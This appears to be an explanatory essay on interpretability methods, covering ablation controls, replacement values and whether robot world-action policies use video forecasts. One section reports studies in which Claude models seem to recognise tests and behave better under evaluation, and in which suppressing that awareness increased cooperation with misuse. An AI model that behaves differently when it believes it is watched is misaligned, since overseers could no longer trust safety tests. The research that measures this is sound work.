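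The fast state shows that zeroing can understate how much a network depends on something. Zeroing it at any single step cost at most 4.5 points of valid paths. Replacing it with the fast state from a different maze cost 43 to 56 points from the fifth step onwards. A likely reason is that the network can rebuild a missing state from the maze in front of it, whereas a state from another maze sends it along the wrong route. (The choice of replacement value can mislead in other ways too, and an ablation without effect may mean that a backup pathway has taken over.)

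### Controls that share the side effects

A control is most useful when it includes every step of the real intervention, even steps that seem harmless. Three studies from 2026 approached this in different ways, and the controls in each had a weakness.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies language models that abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil asked eight models trivia questions and then pushed back with questions like "Are you certain about that?". To find a direction for giving in, they took the average activity before the model switched to a wrong answer and subtracted the average activity before it held firm. They compared only cases from the same question, because the direction might otherwise have separated hard questions from easy ones.

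They then tested each direction on questions not used to construct it. The score is the probability that the direction ranks a case of giving in above a case of holding firm, so 0.5 is chance. They had decided in advance to accept a direction only if it scored at least 0.70 and beat the scores from shuffled labels. For the ablation, they subtracted the direction at three points in every layer, which keeps later layers from restoring it.

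Researchers alter activity in a running model by installing hooks, which are pieces of code that intercept the numbers between one calculation and the next. Aamir and Bin Adil found that the software that supports hooks did not always produce the same text as the faster software they used for their other experiments, even with identical weights. They therefore used the software that supports hooks for both conditions, which differed only in whether the hooks were installed. This is the same precaution as keeping a disabled module loaded. Lower numerical precision also changed about one verdict in ten, which is more than the effect they were trying to measure, so they ran everything at full precision.

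| Model | Score of the direction | Gave in before ablation | Change after ablation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 0.63 (rejected) | 24.0% | −2.1 points (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.71 (accepted) | 21.2% | +1.4 points (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.78 (accepted) | 17.8% | −4.8 points (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Removing the direction from the larger Qwen model cut the rate of giving in by about a quarter. The negative control was to remove the rejected direction from the smaller Qwen model, which did not change its behaviour. Aamir and Bin Adil argue that a change there would have meant the method disturbs models in some general way, and that because there was none, the result in the larger model reflects a specific mechanism.

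The figures don't quite support this. The two Qwen results differ by 2.7 points, and the standard error of that difference is also about 2.7, so the control and the finding are statistically indistinguishable. The control also comes from a different model, so it doesn't show the effect of removing a random direction from the 7-billion-weight model, which is what a sceptic would want to know.

The Llama result is more informative, because its interval excludes an effect as large as the one in Qwen. The Llama direction predicted better than chance whether the model would give in, yet removing it had no detectable effect. However, the hooked software made this model fall into repetition loops in 13% of conversations, compared with under 1% in the faster software. The loops were equally common in both conditions, so they did not favour either, but they mean the model did not behave quite as it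 does in normal use.

Rodrigues and Kang found a subtler side effect when they moved from probes to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites activity as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Each feature is a direction with a strength. Researchers hope these features correspond to meaningful concepts more often than individual units do. Rodrigues and Kang rewrote the puzzle network's activity this way, deleted the 50 strongest features, and converted the rest back into activity. Accuracy per cell on Sudoku fell by 3.6 points in the original network and by 29.6 points in a version they trained with a more exact method of calculating gradients.

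Without a control, those 50 features would look very important, but deleting 50 random features also lowered the score by 29.6 points in the second version, compared with 3.4 in the first. Rodrigues and Kang take the damage as a sign that the dictionary contains something the network relies on, spread over many features. It seems more likely that the loss comes largely from rewriting the activity through an autoencoder, since both conditions did this and no autoencoder reproduces activity exactly. In one dictionary they examined for Sudoku, 88% of the features were active less than 0.1% of the time or never. Fifty features picked at random from it would include about 44 of these, and deleting those should be nearly harmless. A condition that rewrites the activity and deletes nothing would settle the question.

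Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, avoided this problem by subtracting the chosen features from the original activity, which kept whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. They told Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google, to answer deceptively when asked whether statements, such as facts about cities, were true. They then ranked 16,384 features twice, by how closely each feature aligned with an existing truth probe and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to a small change in the feature. The top 100 features in the two rankings had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

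Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 of them changed 27%. Removing an equally small set that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered every question with "True" or "False", so garbled output does not explain the changes. The probe-only features moved the probe's reading about five times as far as the shared ones did, so a researcher who judged the intervention by the probe would have picked the wrong set.

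Part of the contrast comes from how Tiwari and colleagues chose the features. They selected the shared set partly because small changes in it affected the answer, so removing it was likely to have the larger effect. When they chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The random set is also a weak comparison, because most features in such a dictionary are inactive on any given input, and removing an inactive feature has no effect.

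### The form in which information is used

Removing a direction, unlike probing for it, can support the claim that the network's decisions depend on activity along that direction, at the point of removal and on the inputs tested. It provides much less evidence about what the activity does there.

Suppose one direction in a robot's activity tracks how fast a cup is sliding to the right, and its value c is 4 when the speed is 4 centimetres per second. One robot aims 0.5 × c centimetres ahead of the cup. Another checks only whether c is positive or negative and aims 2 centimetres to that side. At this speed, both aim 2 centimetres to the right. If a researcher subtracts the direction, c becomes 0 and both robots aim at the cup, so the ablation can't distinguish them. Setting c to 8 does distinguish them, because the first robot now aims 4 centimetres ahead and the second still aims 2. The edits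 to MolmoBot's wrist angle were also informative because the researchers could compare the size and direction of the edit with those of the movement.

Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation a part is supposed to perform, then predicting where and when an intervention should have an effect and what it should leave unchanged. The direction of an effect can also rule out an explanation. When Tiwari and colleagues removed features related to truth from a deceptive model, 86 answers in one set of 800 statements changed from "True" to "False", only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy did not improve. The features seem to have pushed the model towards saying "True", whereas removing its knowledge of whether a statement is true might be expected to make it more honest, or at least more random.

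Adding a direction can provide evidence that removing it does not. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) studies disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI", which chat models produce more often when the input has the usual formatting that separates the user's turns from the model's. In three models, removing one direction made these disclaimers rarer and adding it made them more common, while a random direction of the same size had little effect. Adding the direction also brought disclaimers back when the formatting was missing. This suggests that the formatting acts through the direction, which removal alone would not have shown. The results don't establish whether the direction represents something like "this is a chat" or simply makes certain phrases more likely.

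### Suppressing the representation of being tested

AI companies test their models for harmful behaviour before release, and a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than with real users. A probe can detect signs of this recognition in the model's activity. Researchers have to suppress the recognition and rerun the tests to find out whether it changes behaviour.

Anthropic inhibited the representations of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6, one of its language models. According to the company's summary, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" in automated audits. The model cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Effects in other evaluations were limited. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes a similar result for a later model, Claude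 Mythos.

The representation appears to affect behaviour, but Anthropic offers two explanations of how. The model may behave better because it suspects a test, in which case it would cooperate with misuse by real users more often than the tests suggest. Or wondering whether a request is a test may simply be part of how the model recognises a suspicious request. In that case it would happen with real users too, and the suppression removed a safeguard that normally works. Both explanations predict what Anthropic observed. thezvi remarks that it should not be hard to test which is right. One way would be to check whether the same representation is active when real users attempt misuse.

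A third possibility is that the intervention weakened the model's refusals for reasons that have little to do with tests, since almost any disturbance might make a model slightly less careful. Ruling this out requires inhibiting random directions by the same amount and showing that misuse rises less. The suppression may also have been incomplete. According to thezvi, it made the model mention tests less often but sometimes had little effect on its unspoken awareness of them.

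More recent work has focused heavily on detecting this awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates a model's activity into ordinary sentences. In one audit, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. Neither had mentioned grading, but the translations described the conversation as a graded exercise. Elsewhere, the translations suggested that the model took a situation for a fake test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. In other cases it appeared to suspect a test, did not mention it and behaved well. Since awareness accompanies both good and bad behaviour, we can't tell from detecting it whether it improves behaviour, worsens it or has no effect.

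Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does. The 43% comes from a second model that reads each transcript alongside the internal evidence and judges whether the two are connected. Like a probe, this method reads the representation without testing whether it changes the model's behavior. Repeating the audits with the representation suppressed, and again with random directions suppressed as a control, would measure the effect directly.

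## Robot policies trained to predict the future and run without predicting it

Robot policies that learn to predict video as well as actions often do better than policies that learn only actions. Training on video may improve the rest of the network (a shaping effect), or the policy may benefit from using the predicted video to choose its actions (a reading effect). Generating video takes most of the computing time in these systems, so engineers want to know whether a policy trained with video prediction can run without it.

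### Fast-WAM

Yuan and colleagues built the Fast-WAM policy to separate the two effects. It starts from Wan2.2-5B, a video generator that had already learned from web-scale video, and adds a smaller network that produces the movements. Both networks learn by removing noise. In training, they receive a mixture

y_t = (1 − t)·y + t·ε,

where y is the true target (a stretch of future video or a series of movements), ε is random noise, and t is the share of noise, from 0 to 1. They learn to predict ε − y, the direction from the target to the noise. To generate something new, a network starts from pure noise, at t = 1, and moves in the opposite direction in ten steps. Training reduces the combined error

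L = L_movement + λ·L_video,

so setting λ to zero trains the robot on movements alone.

The attention mask described earlier keeps information about the future video from reaching the movement tokens. Video training can therefore help the arm only through the layers that process the current image, because both the future-video tokens and the movement tokens attend to the output of those layers. When the robot runs, the software doesn't create future-video tokens. The video model processes the current image once, and the movement tokens attend to the result.

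This differs slightly from a module that is loaded but idle. The video model makes no forecast, but it still encodes the current image, and its activations could contain some information about what will happen next. The experiment tests whether the arm needs a separate forecast.

Yuan and colleagues compared Fast-WAM with three variants. The joint variant generates video and movements together, with attention between them. The video-first variant generates the future video and then chooses movements based on it. The third variant has the same architecture as Fast-WAM and runs the same way, but is trained without the video loss.

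| Variant | Trains on video | Reads future video | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Yes | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Joint | Yes | Yes | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | Yes | Yes | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | No | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing video training lowered average success by 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 on LIBERO. The drop on LIBERO was largest for tasks about spatial relations, from 98.2% to 89.2%. Using the forecast changed average success by about a point at most, lowering it on RoboTwin and raising it on LIBERO. Each policy made about 10,000 attempts on RoboTwin, so random variation between attempts contributes only about 0.4 points to a difference between policies. But the paper gives only one result per variant, and differences between training runs could easily be larger than 0.4 points.

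The average difference is small, but the differences on some tasks are large. On the RoboTwin task of pressing a stapler, Fast-WAM succeeded in 94% of attempts, and the two variants that read the forecast succeeded in 51% and 54%. On moving a stapler onto a pad, Fast-WAM scored 71% and the other two scored 83% and 87%. Both variants did worse than Fast-WAM on the first task and better on the second, so a single unlucky training run is an unlikely explanation. Reading the forecast probably changes what the arm does, but the gains and losses nearly cancel out across 50 tasks.

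The researchers also trained a real robot to fold towels, using 60 hours of demonstrations. Without video training, it succeeded in 10% of attempts and took the longest. Of the three variants with video training, the video-first one succeeded most often, but Fast-WAM finished faster. Part of the difference in speed may come from the delay before moving, since Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to choose its movements and the video-first variant took 810. π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that had already been trained on a large amount of robot data, succeeded more often and finished faster than all of them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the real-world evidence for Fast-WAM limited.

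All four variants, including the last, start from the same pretrained video model, so the 8.0 points measure only what further video training on robot footage adds. This training may teach the network about the robot's own scenes. It may also keep the network from losing what it learned in pretraining while it learns to control an arm. Measuring everything that video contributes would require another variant that starts from random weights or from a model trained only on still images.

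### The opposite result from a student project

A student project for a Stanford course used the same two switches on the same pretrained video model and found nearly the reverse. One switch controls whether the video loss trains the network, and the other controls whether movement tokens can attend to future video. The main design difference is that a single transformer handles both video and movements, with no separate network for the arm.

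The project included two ways of using the forecast. In the joint variant, the network generates video and movements together. In the feedback variant, the network receives the last frame it predicted as input at the next step, alongside the new camera image. All variants were trained on LIBERO for 40,000 steps.

| Variant | Success | Progress | Grasped the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video training | 0.0% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
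| Video training, forecast unread | 1.7% | 15.9% | 15.5% |
| Joint | 27.5% | 55.7% | 62.8% |
| Feedback | 32.5% | 60.6% | 55.8% |

The progress score gives partial credit for the stages of a task. For a pick-and-place task, the stages are reaching the object, grasping it, carrying it to the target and putting it down. The grasp column covers only pick-and-place tasks. Robots that could not read the forecast reached the object in 25–30% of cases but seldom grasped it.

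These figures come from a student report on short training runs. The baseline policy never succeeds, so its success rate can't fall any further and may not reflect a small improvement. The samples are also small. According to the report's appendix, the reading variants made 40 attempts each, so 27.5% and 32.5% are 11 and 13 successes, which is no evidence that feedback is better. The joint variant had scored 42.5% only 4,000 steps earlier. But the unread variant succeeded in only 2 of 120 attempts, so chance variation between attempts can't explain the gap between it and the other two.

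In the joint variant, the video tokens can also attend to the movement tokens, so the switch changes both what the video predictor learns and what information is available to the arm.

With the definitions of shaping and reading effects given earlier, the two studies compare as follows, in percentage points:

| Study and measure | Shaping effect | Reading effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin success | +8.0 | −1.2 to −0.5 |
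| Fast-WAM, LIBERO success | +4.1 | +0.4 to +0.9 |
| Student project, LIBERO success | +1.7 | +25.8 to +30.8 |
| Student project, LIBERO progress | +6.5 | +39.8 to +44.7 |

In both studies, the unread variant never read forecasts during training either, so every row compares separately trained networks.

### Changed scenes and new tasks

Later in 2026, several groups repeated the comparison under conditions that Yuan and colleagues had not tested. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) followed Fast-WAM's architecture and training settings and changed only whether the mask let the movement tokens attend to future video.

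| Test on LIBERO | Reads future video | Doesn't read it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | 97.8% | 96.9% | 0.9 |
| Changed scenes | 67.7% | 53.8% | 14.0 |
| 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 8.5 |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3% | 2.1% | 4.2 |
| New tasks, video only | 69.9% | 5.9% | 64.0 |

The first row reproduces the finding that reading hardly matters in familiar scenes. The changed scenes come from LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark that varies the camera position, lighting, background, object layout, instruction wording, sensor noise and the robot's starting position. The researchers did not retrain either policy for it.

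For the most striking result, in the last row, the researchers trained both policies on three groups of tasks and tested them on a fourth. They also trained the video predictor on footage of the fourth group, without any record of the arm's movements. A policy that reads the predictor can translate the forecast of a new task into movements because it learned to do this on the other tasks. In the policy that doesn't read the predictor, the footage can only improve the image layers, which added less than 4 points.

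Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Faster-WAM*, also found a gap on LIBERO-Plus, where a version of Fast-WAM succeeded in 49.1% of attempts and a joint variant in 66.3%. Their own policy, which reads the video predictor at selected layers, succeeded in 73.6%. When they retrained it without future-video tokens but kept the rest of the design, it succeeded in 51.0%. Success was lower without those tokens under all seven kinds of change, and it dropped most with a moved camera (from 54% to 16%) and with noisy images (from 64% to 33%). Their scores for Fast-WAM and the joint variant in familiar scenes are nearly identical to the ones Yuan and colleagues published, so I would count only the tests in changed scenes as new evidence.

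On a real strawberry-picking robot, their version of Fast-WAM succeeded in 96.7% of attempts in familiar conditions but only 45.6% with new backgrounds, lighting or extra objects. The joint variant succeeded in 55.6% under the new conditions. With about 90 attempts each, the standard error of that 10-point difference is about 7 points, so it is much weaker evidence than the simulation results.

*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) reports two more matched pairs. Access to the forecast raised scores by 16.1 and 14.9 points on LIBERO-Plus but lowered them by 2.3 and 4.0 points in familiar scenes on another benchmark, RoboCasa-GR1. According to the paper, comparisons between separately trained policies cannot show whether the forecast affects the robot's movements at test time.

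By November 2026, *WAMotor* (2026) described the literature as divided between work that treats the forecast as optional at test time and work that finds robots are less robust without it. Both positions can hold if the reading effect is close to zero in familiar scenes and large in unfamiliar ones. The size of the shaping effect in unfamiliar scenes is still unknown. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues included a variant without video training, so if a policy scores 54% without reading the forecast, many of those points might still come from video training.

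### What the arm reads

The policy doesn't seem to need a finished video. Zhou and colleagues took a policy that had learned to read the forecast and stopped the video predictor after one, two or more of its ten steps, without changing any weights. With only one step, the policy scored 8 to 90 points higher than the policy that didn't read the forecast in four tests on one group of LIBERO tasks. The remaining nine steps added at most 1.8 points.

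At the first step, the future-video tokens contain pure noise, but the arm can still read useful information from the network's processing of them because of how the network is trained. At t = 1 the network receives only ε, along with the current image and the instruction, and has to predict ε − y. To do this well it must estimate y, the future video, so its internal activity can contain a rough forecast before any recognisable picture exists. Zhao and colleagues make a similar argument for reading the predictor after one step.

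Zhou and colleagues tested whether the noise tokens help only by giving the network extra computation. They trained variants that replaced the noise with zeros or learned placeholder values. With zeros, success fell from 87.5% to 65.3% in changed scenes and from 97.2% to 9.8% on new tasks with video, so extra tokens alone are not enough. However, the pretrained video model had learned to remove noise and had never seen zeros as input, so the comparison can't fully separate the value of a rough forecast from the harm of an unfamiliar input.

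*iWAM* (2026) uses the same idea in a different policy. The video model runs once, starting from noise, and the policy uses the model's intermediate activations to control the arm without first generating a video.

"Running without predicting" can describe different kinds of policy. One kind may generate no video but still read the activity of a network that is starting to predict, while Fast-WAM reads only the activity for the current image. A researcher who tested the first kind of policy with finished forecasts and with single-step forecasts would find almost no difference, and might wrongly conclude that it doesn't use predictions when it just doesn't need detailed ones.

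### Tests of the released model

Other groups have obtained lower absolute scores for Fast-WAM. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) tested the publicly released version and measured 95.3% on LIBERO, close to the original figure, but 67.3% on RoboTwin, compared with 91.8% in the original paper. Two rival policies also scored well below their published RoboTwin results in this test, so the setup was probably harder or different in some way.

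In every failed attempt, the arm's commands barely changed, by the test's measure. Such attempts made up 32.7% of the total, which equals Fast-WAM's entire failure rate. This odd pattern might come from a problem with the connection between the policy and the simulator rather than with the robot's understanding of the scene.

*UniVEP* (2026) reports 73.2% for Fast-WAM in RoboTwin's tidy scenes. Neither test compares Fast-WAM with versions of itself that read the forecast, so the results cast more doubt on its absolute scores than on the comparison between versions.

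The speed advantage also depends on the setup. Skipping the forecast saves time within one implementation. Zhou and colleagues measured 62 milliseconds without the forecast and 287 with it, while Zhao and colleagues measured 321 and 560 on different hardware. But Mai and colleagues measured a median of 1,418 milliseconds for Fast-WAM, which skips the forecast, more than the 956 they measured for Cosmos Policy, which predicts the future and the robot's movements together.

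### Why the two studies disagree

The simplest explanation for the disagreement is that the student's networks had not trained for long enough. Their 40,000 steps sound like more than the 20,000 that Yuan and colleagues used for LIBERO, but each step used only 7 clips. That makes 280,000 clips, from about 273,000 frames of demonstrations, or roughly one pass through the data. Zhao and colleagues made ten passes in batches of 128, with a learning rate ten times higher. (The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights.)

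In the baseline with neither video training nor a forecast, the student's robot never succeeded. The corresponding Fast-WAM variant started from the same pretrained model and reached 93.5% on the same benchmark, so the tasks don't require a forecast. Perhaps reading a forecast helps a robot learn faster, and the advantage shrinks once robots without one catch up.

Some evidence suggests that the unread variant is not just learning more slowly. It barely improved between 10,000 and 40,000 steps, whereas the reading variants pulled ahead early. A slower network should show some progress over that period, unless its performance stays flat for a long time before improving quickly.

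The shared transformer could matter too. In the student project, the same weights process video and movements. If the movements can't attend to the video, the two tasks may compete for those weights and contribute little to each other. Fast-WAM gives the arm its own network, with initial weights from the video model. Those initial weights are unlikely to explain why the network does well, because in *UniVEP*, training this network from scratch lowered success in tidy RoboTwin scenes by only 1.7 points, to 71.6%. This result doesn't test whether sharing weights is harmful.

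A result from Zhou and colleagues makes me doubt that the shared transformer is the main cause. With only 10 demonstrations per task on RoboTwin, the policy that read future video succeeded in 35.0% of attempts and the unread one in 4.8%. This closely resembles the student's result, but both of these policies had a separate network for the arm. A large reading effect can evidently appear without shared weights when a robot has had too little to learn from. (Few demonstrations and few training steps are different shortages, so the comparison is suggestive at best.)

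Floor and ceiling effects exaggerate the contrast. A robot that already succeeds 97.6% of the time can gain at most 2.4 points from reading a forecast. One way to allow for this is to compare odds, the number of successes per failure. On LIBERO, reading raised Fast-WAM's odds from 41 to 66 in the joint variant, a factor of 1.6, while video training had raised them by a factor of 2.8. In the student project, joint reading raised the odds by a factor of about 22. That estimate is rough because it rests on two successes in the unread variant, but the gap between the projects is still large when measured in odds. The floor effect can't explain the whole contrast, because the progress score is well above zero for every variant and also shows a much larger effect from reading than from shaping.

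One could decide between these explanations by training the shared and separate designs on the same data. Each design would need three variants, one without video training, one that does not read its forecast and one that does, with several seeds for each. The researchers would save checkpoints from one to ten passes through the data and test each in familiar and changed scenes. If the effect of reading the forecast in familiar scenes shrinks towards zero in both designs, the student's result reflects short training. If the effect stays large only in the shared design, the architecture is responsible. A first step requiring less training would be to continue the student's unread variant for ten passes and see whether its performance rises above the floor.

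### Robots that learn to reason in writing

The same question arises for VLAs that write down their reasoning before each movement. The text might include a plan, the current subtask, and the positions of the gripper and relevant objects. Writing it slows the robot down. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025), a robot with reasoning chose movements about once a second, even with optimised software on a fast processor, compared with three or four times a second for a robot without it.

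Chen and colleagues trained a policy on examples with written reasoning but left the reasoning out of a random portion of them, which they call reasoning dropout. The policy learns to act both with and without the reasoning, so running it without reasoning later matches a condition it was trained on.

| Policy | LIBERO-90 simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning in training | 67.4% | 50.5% |
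| Reasoning dropout, no reasoning at test time | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Full reasoning | 76.6% | 77.5% |

In simulation, the shaping effect is 9.0 points and the reading effect is only 0.2. On the real robot, they are 9.9 and 17.1 points, each with a standard error of 6 to 7 points. In the real-robot results, then, the reading effect is fairly well supported, but the shaping effect could be due to chance.

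Chen and colleagues suggest that LIBERO-90, with its 90 tasks, is narrow enough for the policy to memorise what the reasoning would say. The real robot had to handle unfamiliar objects, and without written reasoning it more often picked up the wrong one or hit an obstacle. The pattern for video prediction is similar, except that here, making the simulated tasks harder by moving the objects and adding distracting ones didn't make the written reasoning useful. In the hardest test, the reasoning-dropout policy scored 69.1% without writing any reasoning, and full reasoning scored 68.2%. Whether the text contains something the policy can't work out from the image may matter more than whether the scene is unfamiliar.

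The study also tested a version closer to Fast-WAM, in which the policy was trained to write the reasoning and to choose movements in separate examples. This policy never read reasoning before choosing a movement, even in training, and scored 69.3%, only 1.9 points above the policy trained without reasoning. Another version read the reasoning in some training examples but was never trained to write it, and scored 70.3%. Reasoning dropout, which combined reading and writing, gained much more than either version.

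A policy can benefit at test time from having read something during training, even if it no longer reads it. Fast-WAM's mask blocks the forecast throughout training, so the 8.0-point shaping effect can't include this benefit. A world-action model (WAM) could get it if researchers opened the mask in a random half of the training examples. The same weights could then run with or without the forecast, and comparing the two runs would measure the effect of reading the forecast without the differences between training runs that complicate every row of the earlier table.

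Chen and colleagues also gave a policy meaningless filler tokens, about as many as the written reasoning would have used. Success fell to about 64%, so extra computation doesn't explain the benefit of reasoning, at least in the one-billion-parameter model they used.

### Better probe scores, worse policy

Training can improve a network's representations, as measured by probes, without improving the robot policy that uses them. An undated post on the forum of the developer Menlo, *Why Didn't a Better Encoder Produce a Better Robot Policy?*, describes such a case. The researchers had pretrained an encoder, a network that compresses camera images into a compact representation. Robot policies gained nothing from it, so they trained it to preserve information about objects and scenes and let the robot's own state influence what the encoder extracted from an image. The new representation eventually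 did as well as the raw image patches on their probing tasks.

The policies still didn't improve. In the cleanest benchmark, a policy using ordinary vision succeeded about 90% of the time. The success rate was about 85% with an encoder that ignored the robot's state and about 54% with the more sophisticated encoder. A policy that received the encoder's output in place of vision never succeeded.

The complete failure shows that a good probe score guarantees little. The probes tested for object and scene information, but controlling an arm may also require details they didn't test for, such as the exact angle of a handle. The 54% result is harder to interpret. Replacing vision was a separate variant, so this policy presumably still had the images. If it did, missing information can't be the whole explanation.

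The researchers' explanation is that frozen encoders add little when a robot already has plenty of demonstrations. They plan to test the encoder with only 10 to 100 demonstrations, and under changed lighting and camera positions. Zhou and colleagues found that reading future video helped in these conditions.

The forum thread also suggests that the problem may be tuning, since a new encoder changes the range of numbers the policy receives, and the old training settings may no longer suit them. It proposes training a linear probe to predict the demonstrator's next movement. If the probe did much worse on the encoder's output than on raw image patches, the encoder would have lost information needed for control. If it did equally well, the fault would lie in how the policy was connected to the encoder. To test whether the 54% policy uses the encoder's output at all, the researchers would have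 to swap in the output for a different image.

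## When disabling a module changes behaviour for the wrong reason

A robot arm can fail when its video predictor is disabled even if it never used the forecasts. If the arm was trained with the predictor connected, disconnecting the predictor gives it input unlike any in its training, which alone may make it flail. Taking this as proof that the arm relied on the forecasts would be a false positive. The likelihood of this error depends largely on what the researcher substitutes for the missing output.

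### Zeros, averages and misleading values

Suppose a cup always slides 2 centimetres, to the left or to the right with equal probability. The predictor reports this as a single number m, which is 8 for left and 12 for right, and the arm aims at

aim = p + (m − 10),

where p is the cup's current position in centimetres. A second robot has the same arm, but its predictor is broken and outputs 10 for every cup, so it tells the arm nothing. The table shows how far each replacement for m moves the aim, averaged over both kinds of cup.

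| Replacement for m | Working predictor | Broken predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Average output | 2 cm | 0 cm |
| Output for a cup sliding the other way | 4 cm | 0 cm |

Replacing the module's output with zeros does equal damage to both robots, so it can't distinguish a forecast that guides the arm from a constant that only has to be present. Replacing the output with its average or with a counterfactual value can. The counterfactual value moves the aim twice as far as the average does, because it sends the arm to the wrong side of the cup's current position, while the average sends it to that position.

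Replacing the module's output with its average can also change behaviour for the wrong reason. In this example the average is 10, which would mean that the cup stays still, and that never happens. A third robot might use its left arm if m is below 9, use its right arm if m is above 11, and otherwise not move. This robot never moves if m is set to 10, but if m is set to zero it always uses its left arm, which is correct half of the time.

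By 2024, researchers were using all of these replacements and had not agreed on a standard. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separated two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state that never arose in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace a part's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

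a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L(M(x with A set to a), M(x)) ],

where M is the network, A is the part, x is an input, L measures how far the output moves from that of the intact network, and E is the average over inputs. They search for this constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the average output.

A constant carries no information about x, so the deletion is complete. A random replacement that ignores x does at least as much expected damage as the best constant, because its expected damage is an average over constants. Any further damage from such a replacement must therefore be spoofing. For the first robot, every constant from 8 to 12 is optimal and moves the aim by 2 centimetres on average. Zeroing moves it by 10 centimetres, so 8 of those are spoofing.

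Li and Janson tried this on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as the component's value on another random sentence, and 33% as much as its average value. Most of the damage from zeroing in this model therefore did not come from losing information. The optimal constant can still mislead, since there may be no value that the rest of the network treats as "unknown".

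### Three replacements in one model

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues ran zero, average and counterfactual replacement on the same neurons of a much larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. They wanted to know whether tasks that use the same brain network in people also share neurons in language models. Their 46 tasks cover language and formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

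For each task, they scored every neuron by the difference between its values on the two problems, multiplied by the sensitivity of the model's answer to that neuron. They then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their values while the model worked on another task, and measured the drop in accuracy. The counterfactual value was the one that the neuron takes on the other problem of the pair. These are the drops, in percentage points, when both tasks came from the same domain:

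| Domain | Counterfactual | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

All three methods support the main finding. Replacing one domain's neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by at most 3.6 points, and always by less than in its own domain. But the estimate of how much these neurons matter depends heavily on the method, and is three to eight times as high in the first column as in the second.

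Han and colleagues attribute the larger drops to counterfactual values misleading the model, as the forecast for a cup sliding the other way misleads the arm. How the neurons were selected probably contributes too. The selection score estimates how much swapping in the alternative problem's value would change the answer, so it favours neurons for which that swap has a large effect.

Replacing values with zeros wasn't consistently worse than replacing them with averages, although Han and colleagues avoid zeros in their main analysis because zeros can fall outside the normal range. Zero may not be a very unusual value for a single neuron of this type, but it would be more unusual as the output of a whole video predictor.

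One reason to prefer counterfactual values is that each one occurs naturally in the model. The combination may not, because the swapped neurons describe one problem and all the others describe another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the activity of two neurons always lies within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle's edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. The paper proves that some swaps will leave the normal region unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the neurons.

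Grant and colleagues also measured this in trained models and found that three popular kinds of intervention each shifted the activity away from its normal distribution by more than natural samples vary. They point out that this doesn't make the resulting claims wrong, because a shift is harmless if later calculations ignore it. It is harmful if it triggers behaviour that normal activity would not.

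### Masking the forecast in EWAM

The robot policy EWAM (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is useful for studying these problems because its developers tested the same connection in three ways. It combines a vision-language model, a video generator and a movement network, each with 30 matching layers. In every layer, the movement tokens can attend to the instruction, the current image, the predicted video and one another, while the other tokens attend only within their own model. Unlike Fast-WAM, which skips video prediction at test time, EWAM generates the future video and the movements together.

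The movement tokens attend mostly to the vision-language model in layers 0–9. Their attention shifts from the current image to the predicted video in layers 10–19, and they attend mostly to one another in layers 20–29. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the policy depends on the video in the middle layers.

A policy trained with its movement tokens unable to attend to video in layers 10–19 succeeded in 78% of attempts on RoboTwin's randomised scenes, compared with 83% for the full design. Masking the same connections in a separate, finished policy without retraining it reduced its success rate from 92.80% to 0.25%.

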